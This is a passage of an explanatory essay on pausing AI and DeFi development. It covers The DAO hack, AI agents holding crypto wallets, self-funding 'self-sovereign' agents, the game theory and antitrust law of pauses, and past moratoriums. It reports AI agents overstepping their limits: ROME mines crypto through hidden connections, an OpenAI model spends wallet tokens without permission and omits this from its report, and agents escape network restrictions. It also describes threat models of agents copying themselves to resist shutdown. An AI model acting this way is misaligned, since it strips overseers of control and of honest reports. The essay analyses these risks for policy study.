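Honest investors were stuck too, according to Hacking, Distributed, because anyone who split from the fund would enter a child fund with the same flaw, where the thief could follow and rob them. Ethereum's developers asked the main exchanges to suspend trading in ether so that the thief could not sell it. Some resisted, fearing a panic, DuPont writes, but the major ones eventually agreed. Others used technical countermeasures to slow further attacks.

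Returning the money still required a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that older versions of the software do not accept. Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation backed a version of the software that moved The DAO's ether to a new contract whose only function was to let investors withdraw. Most miners, who at the time ran the computers that approved transactions, installed it, and the change took effect on 20 July.

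Opponents thought this broke the main promise of a blockchain. A letter claiming to be from the attacker argued that the withdrawals were legal because the code defined the fund's rules. Some investors agreed that "code is law", even though they might lose money. Hacking, Distributed had some sympathy with this view, because the developers had never written an independent specification of what the contract should do. It also asked what advantage smart contracts had over paper ones if people could reverse them. But most investors presumably hadn't meant to let one member take a third of the fund, even if the code allowed it.

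A minority of miners refused the change and kept the original record going as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic. It still exists, though Sirer puts its market value at far less than 1% of Ethereum's.

The rescue did what the curators couldn't, but it required Ethereum's best-known leaders, the cooperation of exchanges and a majority of miners, and it divided the network permanently. It also depended on unusual circumstances. The DAO held so much of the world's ether that its collapse threatened Ethereum as a whole, and the thief had to wait almost four weeks to spend the money. If the thief could have cashed out the same day, there would have been no time for the debate.

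### Sirer's view ten years later

Sirer does not want another moratorium. He wrote in April 2026 that the world is ready for a new and better DAO on Ethereum. In his account, the theft ended "YOLO engineering", in which developers wrote code quickly and assumed it would work. Audits became standard, and blockchain researchers began using formal verification. But he expects AI to discover vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them.

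This makes the 2016 timetable more worrying. Vessenes published his warning eight days before the theft, while the review of Slock.it's upgrade was due to take two weeks. Even with faster repairs, a new DAO could respond too slowly if its investors had to review and vote on each one.

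## Why do AI agents with crypto wallets matter to both debates?

The DAO's contract could only follow fixed rules. It could not look for customers, rent a server or change its plans when something went wrong. An AI agent can do all of this, and a crypto wallet lets it pay its expenses. People who want to pause AI worry that money could help an agent escape control. The problem for critics of DeFi is that a protocol that doesn't require users to identify themselves is as open to software as it is to people.

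### A key in place of a bank account

A bank account belongs to a person or company that the bank has identified. The bank can refuse a payment, freeze the account and often reverse a mistake. An AI agent has no legal identity, so it can only use an account that belongs to someone else.

A crypto wallet depends on a private key, a long secret number that the software uses to sign each payment. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature matches the address the money is leaving, but not who signed. Whoever has the key can spend the money, and a program can store a key as easily as a person can.

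If an agent overspends on a company card, the company can ask the bank to cancel the card, but nobody can cancel the key to a crypto wallet. To take the money back, the owner needs a copy of the key and has to move the money before the agent spends it. If the agent has the only copy, the owner can't move the money. Developers can build wallets that require a second signature, but someone has to choose to use one.

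### An agent that launches a pyramid scheme

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that agents with this access create kinds of harm that agents with ordinary money do not. In their main example, someone tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme.

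Suppose the contract takes 1 ether from each new member, keeps 0.1 for the agent and passes the rest to the earliest members until each has received 2 ether. After 1,000 people have joined, the agent has 100 ether and 450 members have doubled their money. The other 550 will get nothing unless more people join.

Marino and Juels call the first source of harm autonomy. It arises because people can pay each other on a blockchain without going through a bank or government, and nobody can normally change or delete a published contract. Even if the police found the agent and shut it down, the contract could keep taking deposits from new victims.

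Anonymity comes from using addresses instead of names. Investigators could see every deposit but might not be able to trace the contract to the agent that wrote it. They might not know that an agent was responsible, so they could not tell how many other agents were running similar schemes.

The third source, automaticity, comes from contracts that pay as soon as their conditions are met, so buyer and seller don't have to trust each other. In the example, the agent bets its profits on the deaths of politicians and publishes a second contract offering a reward for killing them. Criminals are often wary of each other, but this contract would guarantee payment, perhaps long after someone had shut the agent down. An honest company could also unknowingly rent servers to a harmful agent.

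The assassination contract is the most speculative part of the argument. A contract can pay only for what it can check, so an oracle would have to report the death and link it to the person claiming the reward. The pyramid scheme needs no outside information, and people have run such schemes on Ethereum for years.

That history also supports an objection that Marino and Juels anticipate, which is that agents would commit the same blockchain crimes people already commit. They reply that agents can work on a much larger scale, make mistakes and pursue intermediate goals nobody gave them. The reply is convincing about scale but less convincing about the harms being new in kind, since the blockchain protects human fraudsters in the same way. The clearer difference is that police can arrest a human fraudster but not an agent.

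### Error, attack and unprompted behaviour

Marino and Juels begin with three real incidents: an error, an attack, and a case in which an agent did something nobody had asked for.

The error involved Lobstar Wilde, an agent with a $50,000 wallet and a Twitter account. Strangers had created a token called LOBSTAR in its honour and given it 5% of the supply. Its developer, Nik Pash, explained the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote as pashpashpash. The agent's session crashed because a software tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and the new session had no record of the gift. When someone asked for money, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR to send him. It then checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them all.

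The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transfer at $441,000, but the recipient sold the tokens for only around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor, probably because there were too few buyers for so many at once. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) shows that the accident raised the price of LOBSTAR. Marino and Juels mistakenly attribute a 32% rise to SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The publicity also brought in trading fees, and Pash reported that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

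In March 2025, a thief took about 55 ether, worth around $100,000, from AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets. Marino and Juels describe the attack as a command injection, in which an attacker feeds an agent malicious instructions. The thief did use malicious prompts, but entered them through unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard, according to the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025). The maintainer insisted that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*. The attack therefore resembles the theft of a password more than a trick played on an AI model.

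The unprompted case is more worrying, although Marino and Juels give no sum for it. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba were training an agent called ROME, introduced in *Let It Flow* (2025). The agent opened hidden network connections and used processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, earning new coins by doing computing work for a blockchain. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* quotes the researchers as saying this arose "without any explicit instruction".

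A similar case has since emerged at OpenAI. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that in June an internal research model had the task of getting a crypto trading app to run on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. It had no tokens for the fees and failed to get free ones from the usual services. It then wrote a script to check 362 addresses whose recovery phrases, the words that unlock a wallet, were public. It found one with enough tokens and spent them.

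The tokens had little real value, and the model's logs show that it used this to justify spending them without permission. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only in an audit three months later. A wallet with real money would have worked the same way, because a blockchain checks the key but cannot check whether the spender has permission.

These incidents are weak evidence about the scale of the danger. Even at the tokens' paper value, the Lobstar Wilde and AIXBT losses totalled about $550,000, or 0.04% of the crypto losses CertiK counted in the first half of 2026. In all four cases, an identifiable person or company could still switch the agent off. But ROME and the OpenAI model show that an agent can look for cryptocurrency even if its developer never gave it a wallet.

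### Agents that pay their own bills

An agent would be much harder to switch off if it could pay for itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use that term for an AI system that earns money, buys its own computing and keeps running without a human operator. The researchers, from Singapore and Berkeley, describe a progression in four levels:

1. A person pays for the agent's computing and can stop it by ending the process or withdrawing its passwords.
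2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but it still runs on one host, which can shut it down.
3. The agent rents other computers and starts copies of itself, so that closing one copy no longer ends it.
4. The copies also change their methods and code when markets or the rules of online platforms change.

To reach the second level, the agent's expected revenue must cover the combined cost of running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run, or about $168 a week, which would leave an agent with that income about $32 for all its other costs.

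At the third level, the agent has to start new copies faster than others can shut them down. Suppose each copy earns $32 a week after costs, and a new one costs $160 to set up. Each copy can then pay for one more every five weeks. If the average copy lasts six weeks before its hosting company closes it, the copies multiply, but if it lasts four weeks or less, they die out.

Cryptocurrency helps at each level because an agent can't open a bank account in its own name. Some companies already accept it as payment for access to AI models, and cloud services that accept it are emerging. But an agent that rents a model still depends on the company that runs the model. It would need its own copy of the model's weights to be independent of that company, which is one reason publishing weights matters here.

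Qu and colleagues think several things are still missing. Agents struggled to complete long paid projects, and the best one produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the freelance jobs in a test called the Remote Labor Index. In November 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The test doesn't measure profit, and Qu and colleagues want benchmarks that compare an agent's earnings with its costs.

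Small errors also build up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake. The agent Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens because one fact about its wallet was missing from its memory. Agents that rewrite their own code or instructions can also get worse at things they used to do well. Existing agents that partly fund themselves mostly depend on selling novelty tokens, and that income could disappear if a platform changed its rules.

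Qu and colleagues reply to sceptics that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. They call self-sovereign agents a "near-term possibility". The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% supports their view of agents' earning power, but there is much less evidence that an agent could run for months without help.

### Dean Ball's warning

In September 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the arrival of self-sovereign AI is "inevitable". He distinguishes it from rogue AI, which acts against people's wishes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were rogue, but their weights never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have shut them down. A self-sovereign agent might obey the law, but there would be no single place from which to shut it down.

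Ball expects some agents to escape from companies and others to be set free on purpose. He has met people, some of them wealthy, who told him they intend to release swarms of agents. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents*, which introduces an essay by Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, describes less dramatic ways an agent could end up with no owner whom a victim could usefully sue. Its developer could die while it was still running, or a shell company with no assets could own it.

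Ball sees only one natural limit, the cost of computing. He expects competition to push down the price of honest online work until it barely covers an agent's costs, which would make crime attractive. Some agents might search public and semi-public data for secrets to use for extortion. He is very unsure how many agents there will be or how many will turn to crime.

Ball nevertheless opposes a complete ban. He thinks it would shut law-abiding agents out of honest work and push them into crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. He would rather give agents traceable identities and freeze the assets of those that commit crimes.

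The comparison with drugs is imperfect because drug users still want drugs after a ban, which keeps dealers in business, whereas an agent that can't earn enough to pay for its computing stops running. A ban would push agents into crime only if they were able and willing to commit it and it paid better than the work they had lost. Ball's claim of inevitability is also weaker than it sounds, because having a dozen self-sovereign agents would be very different from having a billion.

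### Agents that inherit their protection

Even an AI agent that isn't clever can be hard to stop. Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that the difficulty can come from the systems it runs on. An agent that is easy to shut down on a company's cloud is much harder to shut down on a network with no central operator. They call this difference "infrastructural hardness".

The systems that are hardest to shut down combine blockchains with two other technologies. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner can't look inside. A decentralised hardware network pays many independent owners in crypto tokens for the use of their machines. An agent could keep the key to its wallet in the sealed part of a stranger's computer, and the stranger would not know what the machine was running.

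Hu and Rong compare three cases:

- Spore.fun is a platform where agents run on such a network, issue their own tokens and can create new agents. Even the developers can't read their keys or shut them down.
- Truth Terminal, a chatbot that secured $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, depended on a Twitter account that the company could suspend.
- Freysa controlled a prize fund and would release it only to someone who persuaded it to. Nobody could overrule it, but it had no power over anything else.

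Hu and Rong argue that responsibility "systematically evaporates" in the hardest systems. Each party can reasonably say someone else is responsible, because the chip's maker can't open the sealed area, the computer's owner can't see the program, and the people who approve blockchain transactions don't judge their purpose.

This argument is persuasive about blame but overstates how helpless these people are. A computer's owner can still switch it off without knowing what it is running. One owner's decision would hardly affect an agent with copies elsewhere, but a rule for everyone who rents out sealed hardware might. Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents still depend on token markets and computing suppliers, and that several parties acting together could do what none could do alone. Miners and exchanges acted together in this way when they helped to rescue The DAO's investors.

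### The case for giving agents crypto

Some researchers welcome agents with their own money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) imagines them as "genuine economic peers to humans", with wallets that belong to no human operator and reputations based on their public records. Before hiring an agent, a customer could check that it had completed 500 jobs. But an agent could fake some of that record by hiring itself from a second wallet.

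Auditable payments are a more practical benefit. OpenAI's model left the Sepolia spending out of its report, but it could not remove the payment from the network's public record. Anyone watching the address that held the tokens could have seen them leave the same day. The record would not have shown who had taken them or why, so an auditor would still need to know which addresses an agent used.

A smart contract can also enforce limits that an agent can't get around. If Lobstar Wilde's tokens had been in a contract that released no more than $500 worth a day, its mistake would have cost at most $500. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey that Juels co-edited, argues that crypto tools can protect a whole system in ways that safeguards inside an AI model cannot. It also warns that combining crypto with AI could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents".

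But many of these controls don't need a blockchain. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal called ARS, which would hold an agent's fee in escrow until someone verified the work. For riskier jobs, such as currency trading, the company supplying the agent would have to put up collateral before the agent could handle a customer's money. An insurer could also promise to repay the customer if the agent failed. Banks have long offered escrow, and a company card can have a spending limit.

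Crypto's advantage has to be something else, perhaps lower fees or payments between agents that have no bank. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues call these features promising but want the industry to demonstrate them with figures, because so far it has mostly shown that such payments are possible.

### Does any of this justify a pause?

Marino and Juels ask for more research into safeguards, and Qu and colleagues ask for preventive regulation. Neither group asks for a pause on AI or DeFi, and their findings would not easily support one. A pause on AI training would stop agents from gaining new abilities, but existing agents could keep their wallets. A pause on DeFi might prevent the pyramid scheme, if anyone could enforce it. But a self-sovereign agent doesn't need loans or a decentralised exchange, only customers who pay in cryptocurrency and suppliers who accept it.

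The findings more directly support restricting agents that have sole control of a key and that no person can overrule. Companies could still train models, people could still use DeFi, and agents could still make payments from wallets with a limit or a second signature. The rule would have covered Lobstar Wilde if Pash had no way to overrule its payments. It would not have stopped ROME or the OpenAI model, because nobody had authorised either to get hold of cryptocurrency. Those two cases support better control of AI models, whether or not they have wallets.

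Keeping agents away from crypto would also leave them with other ways to pay. Marino and Juels note that Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Stripe are developing ways for agents to spend ordinary money. A harmful agent could also use a stolen card or a human accomplice's account. These payments would at least pass through a company that could block them.

The x402 standard lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, and some issuers can freeze their coins. An agent paid in those coins is easier to stop than the word "sovereign" suggests. Marino and Juels are less confident in these controls, because money launderers still use stablecoins heavily and an agent could learn to choose coins or exchanges with weaker controls.

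Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out. That may be true of a single agent whose creator is willing to keep paying for it, but a self-funding agent has to replace the copies it loses. In the earlier example, a rule that cut each copy's weekly surplus from $32 to $16 would increase the time a copy needs to pay for another from five weeks to ten. Copies that lasted six weeks would then no longer replace themselves, even if the authorities never found one.

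## Can rival AI companies and states agree to stop?

A pause that some developers ignore can leave people less safe than no pause, so anyone deciding whether to stop has to guess what the others will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, has two simple models of this problem. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma stop only if the penalty for cheating is large enough, while rivals in an assurance game only need to trust that the others will stop too.

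### Two payoff tables

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to stop or to keep racing, without knowing what the other will do. Each pair of numbers gives the value of the outcome to A and then to B. The numbers are made up. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to stop or race. If B stops, A gets a payoff of 3 by stopping and 4 by racing, because it is then the only one still developing frontier AI. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped.

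A penalty can change the result. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a company that races, and *F* the size of the penalty. Racing while B stops is then worth 4 − *dF* on average, and stopping is worth 3, so A stops only if *dF* is more than 1. The penalty has to exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of the companies that race, and 10 if they catch one in ten, which is more than twice the value of winning the race.

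Rivals can impose some of the penalty themselves by starting to race again. Suppose the companies choose every three months whether to pause or race, and always find out if the other has cheated. A cheat gains 1 in the first quarter, then loses 2 in every later one, because both companies are racing and get 1 instead of 3. If the chance of the contest continuing for another quarter is always above one in three, cheating leaves a company worse off on average. But a company that expects a few months of secret work to give it an unbeatable lead doesn't expect to suffer those later losses. This is one reason recursive self-improvement would make a pause harder to keep.

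In the assurance game, winning alone is worth less than stopping together:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Stopping is better when *p* is more than one half, so A will stop without any threat of punishment if it has good enough evidence that B will stop too.

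The threshold is higher for a government that fears a hostile rival. If it values stopping alone at −4 instead of 0, it must be more than 83% sure that the rival will stop. A pause is also harder to agree with more players. Six companies signed Trump's safety accord in September. If any one of them could spoil a pause by racing, each would need better than even odds that all five others would stop. If those five decide independently, each company would need to be about 87% sure of each of the others.

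### Which game are the companies playing?

Axios called the AI race a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if they all slow down but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables. Which one applies depends on what a company would do if it were certain that its rivals had stopped.

Several leaders of the industry say they would stop too. Anthropic said in June that it expected to, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would favour a pause if every company and country joined in. Amodei has since rejected a general pause but still wants agreed limits. These positions are consistent with the assurance game, and they make sense for anyone who thinks a race could end with nobody in control, not even the winner.

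Other people in the same companies may think the main danger is someone else's AI. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each laboratory might believe it is more careful than its competitors and so decide to keep going. For a company that thinks this way, leading alone can still be the best outcome, so the prisoner's dilemma is the better model.

A company's public call for a joint pause doesn't show that it would keep to one. A company that planned to cheat would also call for a pause, since it would gain even more than an honest one if its rivals stopped. A single company with prisoner's-dilemma preferences can prevent a pause, because the honest companies will not stop if they expect it to race. An agreement would therefore need penalties as well as inspections, even if most of its signatories were sincere.

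### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 provide some evidence of how companies behave when a rival stops. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work restart. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was narrower, but much of the work on another model, Astra, was still on hold when OpenAI announced that pause on 18 August. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking.

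OpenAI wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its monitoring is a permanent burden, taking roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. A rival that skipped it could use that power for something else.

Four days before the announcement, Anthropic maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 1 September it disclosed that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, along with outside hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by then. About 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy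 work, and could return to their old jobs only after their teams met security criteria.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic did pause, but it was responding to its own incidents from July, and probably not to OpenAI's pause. The two pauses may well have overlapped without either company relying on the other. This is a poor way to build trust, because in the assurance game restraint encourages a rival to stop only if the rival can see it, and Anthropic published the details after most of its pause was over.

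OpenAI paused a second time after an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. This pause also covered evaluation and tool use. IANS reports that OpenAI would lift the pause only after checking that it had closed the gap in its network filter and testing the system against further attacks. The company resumed work on 1 October. No rival is known to have stopped in response.

Short pauses like these are a weak test of the dilemma because they give competitors little advantage. Carlsmith cites a rate of algorithmic progress that halves the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, two weeks of progress increases effective compute by about 4%. A company can accept falling that far behind after an accident and still be unwilling to stop for a year.

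The pauses did show that staff can change a company's incentives. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Axios also reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that neither company was "acting responsibly". Frontier companies depend on a small number of people whom rivals would gladly hire, so losing them is a real penalty for racing. Staff pressure works best when employees know what their company is doing, and they know far less about what a rival is doing.

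Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the changes "a good first step" but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". For pacing to be predictable, each company would have to say in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic had made such a pledge but dropped it in February.

### Would an agreement between companies be legal?

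US competition law could punish companies for agreeing to a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead warns that a pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

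The risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead examines a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which failed safety tests trigger the pauses:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
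5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett's proposal is more specific than most proposals from the industry, because it has both a trigger and a way to end the pause. They describe several versions. In the voluntary one, each company decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this version because the companies have not agreed to anything. But the companies still face the prisoner's dilemma, changed only by whatever harm public criticism can do to those that don't stop.

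A formal agreement would be stronger but legally much riskier, since a court could treat it as a plain limit on output. In a third version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but not safe. If one company's model proved good at designing biological weapons, the auditor might tell four competitors to stop work on similar models. One company's failed test would then have kept the other four companies' products off the market, even though none of the five had a contract with another.

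Commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove in court that an agreement exists. A company's lawyers could therefore object to the measures that would raise *d* and *F* in the first table.

A safety defence might not work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that judges might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But even a company that won could spend years in court, facing claims for triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys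 general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

Felstead would like the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance on when a pause would come under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. A law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability would be a cleaner solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The law would also provide the penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon, and he opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

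Antitrust law is a good explanation for the lack of a formal agreement, but nothing in the Sherman Act prevents a company from deciding by itself to publish which test results would make it stop. OpenAI has promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards and to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". It could start by publishing its own conditions for doing so.

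### Would China stop?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refuses to pause because, he says, China would not. In June he described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In terms of the tables, he puts an extremely low value on stopping alone. That would justify refusing a one-sided pause in either game, but not a joint pause that both countries could verify.

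Bessent's policy has also been less rigid than the slogan. About a week later, the administration was willing to talk to China about shared risks (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). In October it planned to propose an emergency notification system (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on "super intelligence". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue covers how each side tests advanced models before release and how they tell each other about serious incidents, but includes no commitment to slow down.

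China's published positions neither confirm nor refute Bessent's prediction. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry issued in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and for risk-based testing. It also says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. In July 2025, China published an action plan on global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. These documents are about governing AI while developing it, and they neither offer a pause nor rule one out.

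Beijing might object that a pause freezing each country at its current level would preserve the American lead. A government that is behind may value such a pause much less than the leader does. Suppose China values a joint stop at 2 instead of 4, while racing when the United States stops is still worth 3. The United States could then be playing an assurance game while China faces a prisoner's dilemma. A deal might need to offer China something else, such as access to the benefits of AI or relief from chip controls, to give it a reason to comply. American officials whose goal is to keep the lead would find that hard to accept.

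The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, doubts that states would keep any such deal. It argues that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would not trust each other enough to stop, and would not want foreign inspectors to examine their most advanced software and hardware. Even if inspectors caught a large, powerful country cheating, nobody could force it to comply. When the group tried to create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, people knew what the body needed to do, but rival states would not commit to it.

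Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention*, goes further and calls compliance "strategically irrational" for both Washington and Beijing. This is true if each government would rather win alone than stop together, but not if a government believes an uncontrolled AI would be a disaster whoever built it. Enforcement is the harder problem. If no one can impose a large enough penalty *F* on a superpower, a pause between superpowers can last only while both prefer it to racing and each has good evidence that the other has stopped.

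### Two earlier moratoriums

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous work before. One of the best-known successes began in July 1974, when a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee was particularly worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Several members had developed the techniques themselves, so the request applied to their own work too.

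The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers in universities and industry kept to it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach the following year.

The pause was easy to keep for several reasons. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew each other. They depended on public grants and on journals, so anyone who broke the pause could hardly publish the results without being found out. There was almost no biotechnology industry yet, and a few months' delay did little harm. The pause covered only some experiments, and the conference was the obvious next step. In the terms of the first table, *d* and *F* were both high for a scientist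 who wanted a career, and the reward for racing alone was small.

The biologists' letter worked for scientists who published their findings, but it would not have stopped the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union was building in the same decade.

In the other case, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty, as talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. The talks dragged on, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By then Eisenhower had announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, although it would give notice before resuming tests.

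On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, after preparing in secret during the moratorium. The United States resumed its own tests within weeks. Two months after its first new test, the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever exploded.

Better detection wouldn't have saved this moratorium, because everyone could tell that the Soviet Union had broken it, and Moscow had announced that it would. The problem was that *F* was tiny. The only certain consequence of breaking the moratorium was that the Americans would test too, and a government that had already prepared its own tests had a head start. AI companies could prepare similarly during a pause on training, by storing up chips and ideas.

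Two years later the same three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hardest to verify. Its members have largely kept to it, but it did not end the arms race because the superpowers moved their tests underground. In discussing AI, Hahn argues that arms control succeeded by managing weapons under verified treaties, not by pausing physics research.

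Frontier AI has few leading developers, as in the biologists' case, but it resembles the nuclear case in almost every other way. The commercial and military rewards are huge, rivals can hide some of the work, and a few months may matter a great deal. The comparison favours a narrow pause with an agreed next step over a general pause that lasts until everyone is satisfied.

### A pause on codebreaking

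In December 2026, news broke of a much narrower request. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to a *New York Times* story based on people familiar with the matter, who said the agency had made the request some weeks earlier.

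VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a similar account. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was moving much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the research. It is unclear whether all three companies paused. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

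If it happened, it avoided most of the problems with a general pause. It concerned two or three companies and one line of research, and the NSA had the expertise to check their answers. Each company could reply separately, without the agreement between competitors that worries Felstead. The government also had some leverage. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models after reviewing them out of public view, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". That secrecy might protect the findings from thieves, but it also prevents foreign governments from knowing whether American companies have stopped.

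On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had reported them to the government. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies committed themselves to several precautions:

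- They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.
- They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They will move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years early.

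The companies did not commit to stopping the research. In their statement, they do not mention a request to pause, and they defend testing models' codebreaking abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The companies could have paused some of the work without saying so, but nobody outside could hold them to it.

They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to fix a system, but objects to slowing discovery. She argues that people can trust cryptography only because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories, so stopping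 legitimate research would not stop an adversary from making the same discoveries.

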